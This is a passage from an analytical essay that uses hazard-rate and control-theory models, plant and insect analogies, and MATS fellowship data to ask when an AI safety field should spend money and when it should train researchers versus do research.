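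Cook and Corlouer use all three remedies. They let the growth rate fall to 8.5%, set the discount rate at 2%, and calculate spending only up to 2100. The first two would not be enough in the simple model, because 0.3 × 8.5% = 2.55%, which is still above 2%. Their full model has another safeguard against waiting forever. It maximises the probability of success, which cannot exceed 100%, so waiting forever would give up real chances of success for a limited gain.

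A best plan can exist even when a slowdown in growth is only a possibility. *Optimal Investment and Consumption in a Stochastic Factor Model* (2025) covers investors whose conditions switch at random. A best plan exists if the equivalent of c > ηr holds under all conditions, and none exists if it holds under none. If it holds under only some conditions, the result depends on the switching rates. Suppose the hazard is 4%, money grows at 20% and η = 0.3. The hazard is below the 6% threshold, so no best plan exists. If there is also a 10% yearly chance that growth drops permanently to 8.5%, a best plan does exist. Before the drop, someone waiting for more fast growth faces a combined 14% yearly chance that the AI arrives or the fast growth ends, which is well above 6%. After the drop, the 4% hazard is above the new threshold of 2.55%.

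### One hump in numbers

A Weibull curve with k = 2 avoids these problems because its hazard keeps rising. Suppose the expected arrival is in 5 years and money grows at 25% a year. The textbook chapter *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* gives a formula for the mean, which is 0.886L when k = 2, so the scale parameter L is 5.64 years. The hazard is 2t/L² = 0.0628t, which matches the 25% growth rate when t = 0.25/0.0628, or about 4.0 years. Effort peaks at that point, about a year before the expected arrival.

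The table shows yearly spending rates for a fund that starts with 100 units of money.

| Year | Hazard | Chance of no arrival yet | Spending, η = 0.3 | Spending, η = 0.5 | Spending, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 17.5 | 14.5 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 13% | 88% | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.4 |
| 4 | 25% | 60% | 35.7 | 39.3 | 47.3 |
| 6 | 38% | 32% | 29.7 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| 8 | 50% | 13% | 17.3 | 14.2 | 8.7 |
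| 10 | 63% | 4% | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

In each column, spending rises smoothly for four years, returns to its starting level just before year 8 and then tails off. The peak comes at the same date in all three columns because η appears only in the denominator of the rule, so it cannot change when r − h reaches zero. A higher η makes the rise and fall steeper. Spending doubles between the start and the peak when η = 0.3, and grows more than fivefold when η = 0.7, because diminishing returns are weaker and concentrating money in the best years wastes less of it.

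In this example, spending steadily from the start matters far more than matching the best plan's rise and fall. The best plan's spending peaks in year 4, but with η = 0.5 it has by then used 69% of the fund, measured in today's money. A funder who spends nothing for four years, and then spends as well as possible, gets 44% less expected research than under the best plan. Spending only what the fund earns, a constant 25 units a year, loses about 5%, and a front-loaded plan that spends half of the remaining money each year loses about 6%.

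These figures assume that the funder learns nothing about the hazard except that the AI has not arrived. Huang and colleagues compare two retirees with the same survival odds today, one whose death rate follows a known path and one whose death rate changes unpredictably. If γ is below 1, as it is for research, the second retiree should start by spending the same or less, because money in hand is worth more to someone who can respond to news. They prove this for impatience equal to the interest rate, but the argument also works without impatience. The effect was fairly small in their retirement examples.

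The peak also depends on how long research stays useful. If work helps only when the AI arrives right after it, as with a safety check on the newest model, the arrival density p(t) replaces S(t) in the derivation. Effort then peaks when the density is falling at the rate r, which moves the peak in the example from 4.0 years to 6.4. Cook and Corlouer's second model, in which direct work loses value quickly, has a late peak for the same reason.

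### When success follows an S-shaped curve

The simple model treats every unit of research as equally valuable. Cook and Corlouer instead assume that the probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra research helps little at first, a great deal in the middle, and little again once success is likely. The rule keeps its form, but the hazard is multiplied by the ratio of the curve's slope at today's level of research to the average slope expected at arrival. While a field is on the flat early part, that ratio is below 1, so effort can keep rising even after the hazard passes r. Once the field is past the steep middle, the ratio is usually above 1 and effort starts to fall sooner. The size of the fund also affects the timing, whereas in the simple model doubling the fund only doubles spending at every date. A rich funder may spend enough early on to reach the steep part quickly,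 while a poorer one may save up to reach it later. Several plans can satisfy the new rule, and some are better only than similar plans, so a modeller has to compare their success probabilities to find the best one.

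## When should a field train researchers, and when should it do research?

Researchers who do research remain available to the field afterward, but the field gives up the training they could have given others in that time.

Let N be the number of people in the field and x the number doing research, so that N − x people train newcomers. If each trainer adds g people a year, then

N′ = g(N − x).

The all-out growth rate g is how fast the field would grow if everyone in it trained newcomers full-time. In the earlier example, where two person-years of growth effort added one person, g was 0.5. The model leaves out the time it takes to train someone and the limit on how many people one mentor can take. It assumes newcomers can immediately do research or train others as well as anyone else.

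### The switch rule

Suppose that returns are constant, so twice as many researchers produce twice as much research. Someone who spends a month on research adds one researcher-month. Someone who spends the month training adds g/12 of a person, and a whole person can do research until the AI arrives, which is m(t) years away on average. The month of training therefore yields g·m(t) researcher-months. Training is better if g·m(t) is above 1 and research is better if it is below 1. If the expected remaining time keeps falling, the field should train until

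**m(t) = 1/g**

and do only research after that. The comparison is the same for every person in the field, so a mixture of training and research is never better than having everyone do one or the other. Control theorists call such a plan "bang-bang".

If the arrival date is known, m(t) is the time left, and training should stop 1/g years before that date. For g = 1/3, that is three years. *Toy problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives the same rule for someone who has N days and can either multiply their productive capacity by F each day or use it. The best plan is to build capacity until day N − 1/ln(F), where ln(F) is the growth rate g. In another version of the puzzle, each day of building adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, and the best plan is to build for half the time. With 30 years to go, the field should train for 27 years if capacity compounds at g = 1/3, but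 for only 15 if it grows by a fixed amount each year.

A commenter on the post pointed out that strategy games pose the same problem with an uncertain end date, and admitted that they sometimes build for too long and get "caught unprepared by an attack".

If the hazard is constant, m(t) is 1 divided by the hazard, so training is worthwhile only if g exceeds the hazard. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues implied a hazard of 38–92% a year, so training would be worthwhile only if the field could grow at least that fast. The expert panel's hazard stayed below 3% a year, so by its estimates 3% growth would be enough.

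But a constant hazard also means that the better choice never changes. If training is better today, the field trains every year and never does any research. The log-normal curve fitted to Ord's 12-year median has the same problem. Its expected remaining time never drops below 14 years, so a field that could grow by 10% a year would train forever. As Cotton-Barratt (2015) noted in *How valuable is movement growth?*, movement building cannot always be better than direct work.

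A hazard that keeps rising does produce a switch date. For the Weibull curve from the spending example, with k = 2 and an expected arrival in 5 years, the expected remaining time is m(t) = 5·exp(z²)·erfc(z), where z = t/5.64 and erfc is the complementary error function. This remaining time falls from 5 years today to 4 at year 1.2, 3 at year 3.0 and 2 at year 6.2.

| All-out growth rate g | Switch to research | Chance the AI arrives first | Growth of the field by the switch | Expected researcher-years per founding member |
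|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Year 1.2 | 4% | 1.3-fold | 5.2 |
| 1/3 | Year 3.0 | 25% | 2.7-fold | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | Year 6.2 | 71% | 23-fold | 13.3 |

If nobody ever trained, each founding member would do 5 researcher-years on average.

In the last row, the field keeps training for more than a year after the expected arrival date. This is consistent with the rule, because an AI that has not arrived by year 5 is still 2.3 years away on average. But 71% of the time, the AI arrives before the field has done any research. In the other 29%, a field that began with 100 people has almost 2,300 and does so much research that it raises the average. The plan depends on the calculation's assumption that the two-thousandth researcher in year 7 is as useful as the first researcher in year 1, which is hard to believe.

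### Adding diminishing returns

Now suppose x researchers produce x^η research a year, as in the spending model. The first few researchers add the most, so the field loses a lot of research if nobody does any for years.

Training works like interest here. If someone trains today instead of doing research, and the people this adds go on to train others, the extra headcount grows at the rate g. After τ years, the field can take e^(gτ) trainers off training for a day and have them do research, which brings headcount back to what it would have been. One researcher-day given up today therefore buys e^(gτ) researcher-days later. A fund that earns interest at the rate g offers the same terms, so the spending rule from the previous section applies with g in place of r:

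**growth rate of research labour = (g − h(t))/(1 − η).**

This exchange is possible only while some people are still training researchers. Once everyone is doing research, no trainers are left to switch, and the size of the field limits how much research it can do.

We can find when that happens by comparing the last trainer's two options, training and research. Her recruits would join a field whose size no longer changes, so each would add ηN^(η−1) to research every year until the AI arrives. She would add the same amount each year by doing research herself. The factor therefore cancels, which leaves m(t) = 1/g again. Diminishing returns change how the field gets to the switch without changing its date.

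After the switch, research stays level until the AI arrives. A funder can move money from year 8 to a better year, but a researcher's time in year 8 can only be used that year.

The next table follows two fields of 100 people, both with η = 0.5 and the same timeline as before.

| Year | Field size, g = 1/3 | Doing research | Field size, g = 0.5 | Doing research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 34 | 100 | 11 |
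| 2 | 137 | 101 | 224 | 66 |
| 4 | 144 | 144 | 397 | 228 |
| 6 | 144 | 144 | 507 | 480 |
| 8 | 144 | 144 | 508 | 508 |

With g = 1/3, about a third of the field does research from the start, and the field grows only 1.4-fold. With g = 0.5, 11% does research from the start, and the field grows fivefold. In both cases, the field grows much less than it would under constant returns.

In both fields, research labour rises and then levels off, while the share of people who train falls throughout. In the slower-growing field, the number of trainers starts at 66 and falls from then on, reaching zero at year 3.0. In the faster-growing field, it climbs from 89 to nearly 180 soon after year 3, then drops to zero by year 6.2.

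The gain from this training is modest. The best plan produces 2.5% more expected research than no training when g = 1/3 and 18% more when g = 0.5. Training everyone until the switch date, as the constant-returns rule recommends, produces 25% less expected research than no training when g = 1/3 and 44% less when g = 0.5. So with a five-year expected wait and this η, a field risks more by putting everyone into training than by putting everyone into research.

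A lower η moves more people into research early. Cook and Corlouer guessed that η is 0.3 for research. With that value and g = 0.5, 24% of people start in research and the field grows 3.7-fold. The switch still comes at year 6.2.

Diminishing returns do not always rescue the model from training too long. With a constant hazard c below g, the best plan keeps a fixed share of the field in research:

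share in research = (c − ηg)/[g(1 − η)].

For g = 1/3, η = 0.5 and a hazard of 25%, the share is one half. But the formula requires the hazard c to exceed ηg, which is 17% in this example. If the hazard stays below that, there is no best plan, for the same reason as with a fund. A field that can grow faster than money has this problem at higher hazards than a fund does. However, the problem arises only if growth can last forever, and a field would eventually run out of people to recruit.

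### When people leave

People leave for other jobs, so a recruit may not stay until the AI arrives. If a fraction a of the field leaves each year, the growth equation becomes N′ = g(N − x) − aN.

*Elements of Optimal Control Theory*, a set of lecture notes, solves this problem for a wasp colony with a known end of season. Workers can raise more workers or raise "reproductives", the young queens and males, and the colony's success depends on how many reproductives it has when the season ends. Reproductives accumulate in the same way as research does, and workers die at a rate µ. If b is the rate at which workers can add workers, the colony should switch to reproductives at

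t = T + (1/µ)·ln(1 − µ/b),

where T is the end of the season. For a field, b is g and µ is a. With g = 1/3 and 10% of people leaving each year, training should stop 3.6 years before a known arrival date, compared with 3.0 years if nobody leaves.

If the date is uncertain, a recruit's research can end because the AI arrives or because the recruit leaves. Under constant returns, the attrition rate therefore adds to the hazard when calculating m(t). In the five-year example, 10% attrition brings every switch date forward by 1.6 years, from year 3.0 to 1.4 when g = 1/3 and from year 6.2 to about 4.7 when g = 0.5. When g = 0.25, the field should not train anyone.

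With diminishing returns, attrition has a smaller effect on the switch date because each departure makes the remaining researchers more valuable. For η = 0.5, the switch moves forward by only half as much, to year 2.2 when g = 1/3. Attrition also makes the research profile hump-shaped. A field of 100 starts with 48 people in research and has all of its roughly 98 people in research by year 2.2. After that it no longer replaces people who leave, and research falls by 10% a year. The earlier table has a flat stretch only because nobody left in that case.

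Total headcount hardly changes before the switch in this example, so nearly all the training goes into replacing people. Someone who measured the field's success by net growth would conclude that mentoring had achieved nothing, even though the number of researchers had doubled.

### Teachers and researchers

Governments faced this choice with scientists in general long before anyone faced it with AI safety. Intriligator and Smith (1966), in *Some Aspects of the Allocation of Scientific Effort Between Teaching and Research*, a study for the RAND Corporation, asked how a country should divide its new science PhDs between the two careers. Lee and Leitmann (1997), in *On One Aspect of Science Policy Based on An Uncertain Model*, wrote a later version of the model as

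E′ = vgE − δ₁E

R′ = wgE − δ₂R.

E is the number of teaching scientists and R the number of research scientists. Each teacher produces g new scientists a year, of whom a fraction v become teachers and a fraction w become researchers. The rates δ₁ and δ₂ cover death, retirement and career changes.

In Intriligator and Smith's version, every new scientist goes into either teaching or research, and the planner chooses the split within set limits. The planner cares how many scientists of each kind there are, both during the planning period and at its end. They also worked out a special case where the aim is to reach a given scientific capability as quickly as possible.

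Their planner can direct only newcomers, whereas the switch rule lets the whole field change jobs at once, which makes a large difference to when training should stop. Suppose that the arrival date is known, nobody leaves, and each newcomer stays in one career for good. With τ years left, a newcomer who goes into research contributes τ researcher-years. A newcomer who goes into teaching adds g researchers a year, who contribute gτ²/2 researcher-years in total. The two are equal when τ = 2/g, so the last new teacher should start 2/g years before arrival. For g = 1/3 that is six years, twice as long as under the switch rule. AI safety mentors usually do research as well and can shift their time between the two, so the switch rule probably describes them better than the planner's model does, though it would describe professional teachers or fellowship staff less well.

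Lee and Leitmann looked for a rule that would bring a country close to a target number of teachers and researchers for any values of g and the departure rates within known bounds. They chose this over looking for the best plan because policymakers do not know those values exactly. In their simulations the targets were 100 teachers and 120 researchers, each teacher produced about 1.5 new scientists a year, and about a third of the scientists left each year.

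Sending a constant fraction of new scientists into teaching worked badly. At 32.5%, for example, the number of teachers grows by 0.325 × 1.5 − 0.35 = 14% a year and does not stop at the target of 100. Lee and Leitmann's rule instead adjusted the fractions to the current numbers. In a version with a target only for teachers, the number of teachers got close to 100 within three years, whether the country started with 30 or 150. Lee and Leitmann also simulated a country with many researchers but few teachers. The number of researchers fell below its target and took about a year and a half to recover. The example suggests that a field can look healthy because it has many researchers when it already has too few teachers to train the next ones.

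Both versions assume that teachers only teach and researchers only do research. Freitas and Macho-Stadler (2014), in *On the joint production of research and training*, looked at a senior scientist who divides her time between a project and training a junior colleague. The junior's skill is q = a·e_G, where a is the junior's innate ability and e_G is the time the senior spends on training. The project is worth (α + δq)·e_R, where e_R is the senior's research time, α is her own productivity, and δ measures how much the junior's skill helps.

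Training and research multiply each other here, so it can be best to do some of each even if the senior cares only about this one project. Her best training time is then

e_G = t/2 − α/(2aδ),

where t is her total time. If t = 1, α = 0.5 and aδ = 1, she should spend a quarter of her time on training. If the junior is weak or cannot help much, the formula gives a negative number and she should not train at all.

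A mentor whose trainees help with her own research has a reason to combine training and research regardless of when AI arrives. The train-or-research model leaves out this help, so it probably overestimates how much research a field loses by training. Mentors get less of this help from short courses and fellowships in which trainees work on separate projects.

### Plants and insect colonies

An annual plant can grow leaves, which help it to grow faster, or make seeds, which are all that survives the winter. Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, showed that if the length of the season is known, the plant should put everything into growth and then switch completely to seeds at

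t = T + r/R − 1/(RL).

T is the end of the season, R is production per unit of leaf weight, and L is the share of the growing plant made up of leaves. R times L is the plant's growth rate, so the last term is 1/g from the switch rule. The term r/R moves the switch later because the plant can reuse a fraction r of its leaf weight to make seeds at the end.

Cohen found that when the length of the season is random, the transition should be gradual, and more gradual the more the length varies. Amir and Cohen (1990), in *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, later found that a sudden switch is still best for maximising expected seed yield, but that to maximise the expected logarithm of yield, a plant should usually spend a long period producing leaves and seeds together. This yields fewer seeds on average, but the yield varies less and extinction is less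 likely.

The logarithm matters because each year's growth multiplies the lineage's size. If a lineage produces no seeds in one bad year and has none left in the soil, it dies out regardless of its earlier successes. Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness*, credit King and Roughgarden's *Graded allocation between vegetative and reproductive growth for annual plants* (1982) with first finding this mixed growth in a continuous-time model.

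Koshkin and colleagues cover both cases with one model, in which plants maximise the expected value of y^α/α, where y is the total seed mass. The ordinary average corresponds to α = 1 and the logarithm to α = 0. If α = 1, growth is proportional to size at a rate k, and death is equally likely at any time up to a limit, the plant switches when the longest it could still live is 2/k. Its average remaining life is then half of that, 1/k, which is the rule m = 1/g.

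When α is below 1, mixed growth becomes possible, but only if the uncertain part of the season is long enough. Growth also ends earlier. With the logarithm, the mixed period ends when the maximum remaining time is 2.79/k and the expected remaining time is 1.4/k. A field with g = 1/3 would then end all training when the expected remaining time is 4.2 years instead of 3.

Diminishing returns within each year did not move the switch date, but the plant's diminishing returns on its lifetime total do. By the time a late recruit contributes, that total is already large and adding to it is worth less, so recruits' work matters least in the futures where they do the most of it. A safety field should therefore stop training at 1/g if its returns diminish with the number of researchers working in a given year, and earlier if they diminish with the total amount of research done.

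The biological case for the logarithm does not transfer to AI, because it depends on many successive seasons and on bad seasons hitting the whole lineage at once. Koshkin and colleagues find that the right objective moves from the logarithm towards the ordinary average as individual plants' lifetimes become less correlated. AI's arrival would end every safety researcher's useful work at the same time, but it would happen only once. A planner using the logarithm needs another reason, for example that the first findings about how to control an AI are far more valuable than later refinements. Taken literally, the logarithm also makes a future with no research infinitely bad, which is too strong.

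Even with the logarithm, uncertainty often does not justify a gradual transition. In *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, Mitesser and colleagues (2007) added random season lengths to the standard colony model, which they credit to Macevicz and Oster. Their colonies maximise the geometric mean of the number of reproductives across years, which is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of that number. As season length became more variable, the best switch date moved earlier, but the switch stayed sudden until the variation was extreme.

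This is because a sudden switch already provides some insurance. Mitesser and colleagues estimated that in one bee, *Lasioglossum malachurum*, each worker can raise about 0.15 offspring a day and about 5% of workers die each day. At those rates, the formula from the lecture notes puts the start of reproduction roughly eight days before the end of a season of known length. The season averages 50 foraging days, with a standard deviation of about 5. If it ends five days early, the colony still has three days to reproduce, so complete failure is rare.

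Real colonies of this bee in Würzburg, Germany, raised workers and reproductives together for about 11 days. The model predicted no overlap if season lengths follow a uniform distribution, and less than five days if they follow a normal distribution, so uncertainty about the season does not explain the bees' behaviour. *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects*, a thesis on the same kind of model, reports that two species of wasp do switch suddenly from raising workers to raising reproductives, while Mitesser and colleagues list wasps and bumblebees that switch gradually.

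A gradual change has several other possible explanations. In the thesis, colonies can do best by producing workers and reproductives together if extra resources bring decreasing returns, as in the model with η below 1. For plants, Fox (1992) argued in *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation* that models predict separate phases because they assume growth and reproduction are independent. Freitas and Macho-Stadler dropped a similar assumption for senior scientists and also got a mixture instead of separate phases.

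Mitesser and colleagues suspected either that each worker becomes less productive as the colony grows or that the queen cannot lay eggs fast enough. Their early calculations supported the limit on egg-laying. A large colony may have more workers than it needs to feed every larva the queen can produce, and the extra workers then don't speed up its growth.

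## How does limited mentoring capacity change the ramp-up?

In the train-or-research model, newcomers could do research or train others from the day they joined. Now suppose that a full-time mentor can train k people a year, and each trainee needs τ years before doing research or mentoring anyone. The numbers below use k = 0.5, so each new researcher takes two years of full-time mentoring.

### How fast the field can grow

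Suppose everyone who has finished training mentors full-time. The people who finish at date t started τ years earlier, when N(t − τ) mentors were available, so

N′(t) = k·N(t − τ).

If the field grows steadily at the rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ) when those trainees started. Dividing both sides by N(t) gives

**g = k·e^(−gτ).**

g appears on both sides of the equation, but you can find it quickly by trial and error. With a one-year lag, a guess of 35% gives 0.5 × e^(−0.35) = 35.2%, which is close enough.

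| Training lag | Fastest steady growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years from a standing start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.4 years | 7.4-fold |
| 1 year | 35% | 2.0 years | 3.0-fold |
| 3 years | 24% | 2.9 years | 1.5-fold |

The steady rates assume the field already has trainees at every stage. The last column is for a field that starts with none. With a three-year lag, nobody finishes training in the first three years, and the field grows by 50% in the fourth year.

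A lag also reduces the benefit of having each mentor take more people. Without a lag, doubling k doubles the growth rate, but with a three-year lag it raises growth only from 24% to 35% a year. Cutting the lag to one year instead would have about the same effect. A tenfold increase in k, to five trainees per mentor a year, raises growth only to 67%.

### The last worthwhile training date

A mentor who gives up a year of research gets k graduates in return. They do research from graduation until the AI arrives, unless it arrives before they graduate. For someone who starts training at date t, the expected working time is therefore

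w(t) = [S(t + τ)/S(t)] · m(t + τ).

The term w(t) is the chance of graduating before the AI arrives, multiplied by the expected remaining time at graduation. Under constant returns, training is worthwhile as long as k·w(t) is above 1. With no lag, this condition is the same as the switch rule given earlier.

This example uses the earlier Weibull timeline, with a shape parameter of 2 and an expected arrival in five years. Earlier sections called the shape parameter k, but here k means only trainees per mentor. Mentors should stop taking trainees once the expected working time falls to two years, which happens at year 6.2 with no lag, year 3.2 with a one-year lag and year 0.4 with a three-year lag.

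Someone who starts three years of training today has a 75% chance of finishing before the AI arrives and, if they finish, can expect another 3.0 years of work. This averages 2.3 years of work per trainee, so a year of mentoring yields 1.13 researcher-years. This gain of only 13% disappears within five months. If training took more than 3.4 years, it would not be worthwhile even today.

Mentors have to stop three years earlier to make up for the working time lost to a one-year lag, because the expected remaining time falls slowly on this timeline. It takes more than three years to drop from 3 years to 2.

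A field with a long training lag should start training early and stop early, even though it grows more slowly. If training takes three years, researchers who are needed in year 4 have to start in year 1, and there is no time left to fix a shortage in year 4.

People can often do useful research before they can supervise others, so the lag before working may be shorter than the lag before mentoring. If graduates can work after one year but mentor only after three, the fastest steady growth rate is 24% a year. The three-year lag limits growth because only mentors can train more people. But the last trainees never need to mentor anyone, so the one-year lag sets the stopping date, which stays at year 3.2.

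When training takes time, diminishing returns make the last worthwhile date earlier, although they had no effect on it when training was instant. People already in training keep graduating for another τ years, so each additional graduate joins a larger field. If these graduates make the field 20% larger and η = 0.5, a late graduate adds about 9% less research. With a one-year lag, this moves the last worthwhile date from year 3.2 to year 2.8.

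### Why money cannot buy a late surge

The rule above assumes that each trainee takes two mentor-years, however many people start at once. Under that assumption, the field should train as many people as it can until the stopping date and nobody afterwards. In practice, each trainee probably takes more mentor time when the field trains people faster. Interviewees in MATS's talent study warned that growing too quickly can overwhelm an organisation's existing staff.

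If training n people in a year takes n²/10 mentor-years, then training 20 people takes 40 mentor-years and training 40 takes 160. Training the 40 over two years, 20 a year, takes 80 mentor-years, half as much as training them all in one.

The field should add trainees until one more would take as much mentoring time as that person can expect to work, w(t). When the field takes on n people a year, an extra trainee takes n/5 mentor-years, so the best intake is 5·w(t) people a year. With a one-year lag and the same timeline, and assuming that graduates only do research, that is about 20 people a year today, 13 in year 2, 9 in year 4 and 6 in year 6. The field trains fewer people at the start than it could, but it no longer stops suddenly and keeps training a few people long after year 3.2.

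The same limits apply to spending. In the earlier spending example with η = 0.5, the best plan raised spending 2.7-fold over four years. If the money goes on salaries, the field needs 2.7 times as many people. With a three-year training lag and nobody already in training, it could have only 1.5 times as many, even if everyone mentored instead of doing research. If money comes less than one training lag before the AI arrives, it adds no newly trained people in time.

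In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from around the start of 2026, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd described hiring managers who had money and clearly needed staff but could not find people who met their standards. He said the main question for a fast-growing organisation is whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and can soon do some managing themselves.

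A late surge could still come from people who need little training. According to MATS, when frontier AI companies need people to build safety research into their products, they mostly use engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. A company that became alarmed about AI risk could presumably move many of these engineers onto safety work within weeks. Late funding can also buy computing power, but neither the engineers nor the computing power replaces someone who can choose a research direction and supervise others.

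### What the fellowship numbers show

The figures below show how MATS's fellowship has grown. They come from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* pages and from an alumnus's profile, *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*. The 2026 figures are what MATS planned before the summer.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | about 2.3 |
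| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

MATS expanded by finding more mentors. In four years, its number of mentors grew 14-fold while its number of fellows nearly quadrupled, so each mentor now has fewer fellows on average.

These cohorts could have been larger without running out of willing mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have room for 80 fellows. The following summer, MATS had 115 prospective mentors and ran the programme with 57. With more places and the money to fund them, MATS would therefore have provided more mentoring. Some of it might have been worse, since MATS chooses mentors partly on experts' opinions of their research.

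The apparent conflict with the talent study arises because the two are about different commitments. A fellowship mentor might give each fellow an hour a week for three months, whereas an employer needs someone to supervise a new hire for years. In the study, organisations that could not spare anyone for this hired only people who needed little supervision and relied on references from colleagues they trusted. The shortage of supervisors therefore mostly affects fellows after the fellowship, when they look for jobs.

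The study is weak evidence for how severe that shortage is. One person at MATS conducted and analysed all 23 interviews and wrote the report, and MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. The report contains impressions, mostly about technical work, and no count of hires that fell through for lack of a supervisor. MATS also trains people for these jobs, so it has a stake in the answer. Some of the larger organisations had enough supervisors but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount. When a reader asked how well the 2024 edition's predictions had held up, the reply was that MATS had not formally checked.

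### How many people can one mentor train?

None of these data measure k. The ratio of fellows to mentors can't be used as an estimate of k, because mentors spend most of the week on other work, some fellows have more than one mentor, and many fellows are not yet independent when they finish.

Counting meeting hours gives a much lower estimate of the mentor time each trainee needs. MATS's *Autumn 2026* tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and two or three hours is common at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit. One hour a week for 12 weeks and then a six-month extension adds up to about 38 hours. At that rate, a mentor who spent 1,800 hours a year only on these meetings could support 47 fellows. Nobody could do this, because mentors also choose fellows, plan projects, comment on drafts and answer messages between meetings. But the calculation suggests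 that two full years of a mentor's time per trainee could be much too high.

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team managed 18. If each employee took three years to become independent, a manager with 15 of them would produce five independent researchers a year, ten times the k used above. But these employees have already passed a very selective hiring process, so five is probably too high for newcomers.

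Uncertainty about k affects the growth rate less than it affects the last date when training is worthwhile. With a three-year lag, increasing k from 0.5 to 5 raises growth from 24% to 67% a year, but moves that date from year 0.4 to about year 8. Recommending a particular date for a field to stop training would require a much better estimate of k than anyone has.

The lag is a little easier to estimate. Applications for the summer 2026 MATS fellowship closed in January, and the main programme ran until August. MATS says about 75% of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months, so they finish 14 to 20 months after applying. They may need more time before they can work without supervision, and more again before they can mentor.

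MATS's next cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, so a fellow who takes a six-month extension will finish around October. In November, the AI Futures Project forecast roughly even odds that AI would outdo top experts before 2028. If that happened, the fellow would have at most a few months of independent work before human research stopped mattering much.

### Low acceptance rates and uncertain selection

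For summer 2026, 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. The other 2,077 were not all researchers lost to the field for want of mentors. Only 804 applicants got as far as applying to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. Mentors were therefore prepared to rank only 63 people beyond the 126 who received offers, and those 63 went on a waiting list.

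However, mentors never looked at most of the applicants. MATS first scored applications with a language model and cut the pool by about 60%, to a size mentors could review. This probably eliminated some good candidates, but nobody knows how many.

Applications are a poor guide to who will do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application information, such as education and coding-test scores, with mentors' later ratings of fellows. This information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts, with 55 to 67 fellows in each analysis. Only people who got in have ratings, which makes applications look less informative than they would be across everyone who applied, but fitting several features to so few people makes them look more informative.

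Mentors therefore learn much about trainees only by working with them, and they spend some of that time on people who never become independent researchers. If half of trainees never do, k falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the fastest possible growth with a one-year lag falls from 35% to 20% a year.

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, and there is no comparison group of similar people who were turned away. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni about how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 who responded, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. People who are doing well are more likely to answer such a survey. The answers also suggest that part of the benefit is helping employers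 find and trust people who could already do the work, which is useful when supervisors are scarce but is different from producing new researchers.

### Stretching scarce mentors

A field can loosen the mentoring limit by raising k or by shortening the training lag. Starting from k = 0.5 and a three-year lag, doubling k moves the last worthwhile training date from year 0.4 to year 2.6, while cutting the lag to one year moves it to year 3.2. The two changes have almost the same effect on growth, so shortening the lag is slightly better on this timeline if the graduates are just as good.

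Research managers are one way to raise k. At MATS they meet most fellows and mentors every week, help with stalled projects and coordinate the work, which leaves mentors more time for technical advice. Kidd thinks people who can do this will become the most sought-after in the field within a year or two. They are already the hardest to find for organisations with 10 to 30 staff, because the job needs both management skill and research experience. Research managers may therefore come from the same small group as mentors. Kidd proposes splitting the job between one person who manages the research and another who manages the people. The people manager needs less research experience, so the field can recruit more widely for that role.

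Group supervision saves time more directly. A mentor with six fellows needs six hours a week to meet each for an hour, but only one or two for a single group meeting. Several mentors in MATS's summer 2026 cohort worked partly this way. One planned a weekly hour with each fellow plus a two-hour group meeting, and another held his scheduled meetings only in groups. In the largest stream, some project teams met daily without a mentor.

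In one biosecurity stream in MATS's autumn cohort, a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student also gives each fellow feedback about once a week. If people can supervise some of the work before they are senior, that also shortens the lag before they can mentor, which is the lag that limits growth. The risk is that inexperienced supervisors pass on poor judgment about what to work on. The MATS interviewees considered good judgment about this the hardest skill to develop.

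The case for shorter training is more mixed. Some organisations suggested four-week work trials to MATS, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but would lose the research that fellows would have produced. Organisations also said that three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A four-week trial could show whether someone suits a particular employer, but it could hardly replace the training.

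A less demanding idea from the same interviews is for mentors to write a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed and independence. Employers give little weight to ordinary academic references, because every professor praises every student, but they give much more to a reference from a safety researcher they know. The evaluations would let a second organisation use what the first mentor had learned, though they would not train anyone faster.

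MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. This raises the number of fellows only if enough mentors can take part more often or new ones keep applying. Kidd estimated that mentor applications were growing by about 50% a year, twice as fast as the field, so new mentors will probably keep applying for now.

### AI tools and junior researchers

AI coding tools do not seem to solve the problem. The organisations that MATS interviewed mostly reported that senior engineers got far more from the tools than junior engineers did, because they could recognise badly designed code and correct it. Junior engineers often accepted what the AI produced, and someone had to rewrite it later. Within two to five years, the organisations expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with good research judgment who can direct AI systems.

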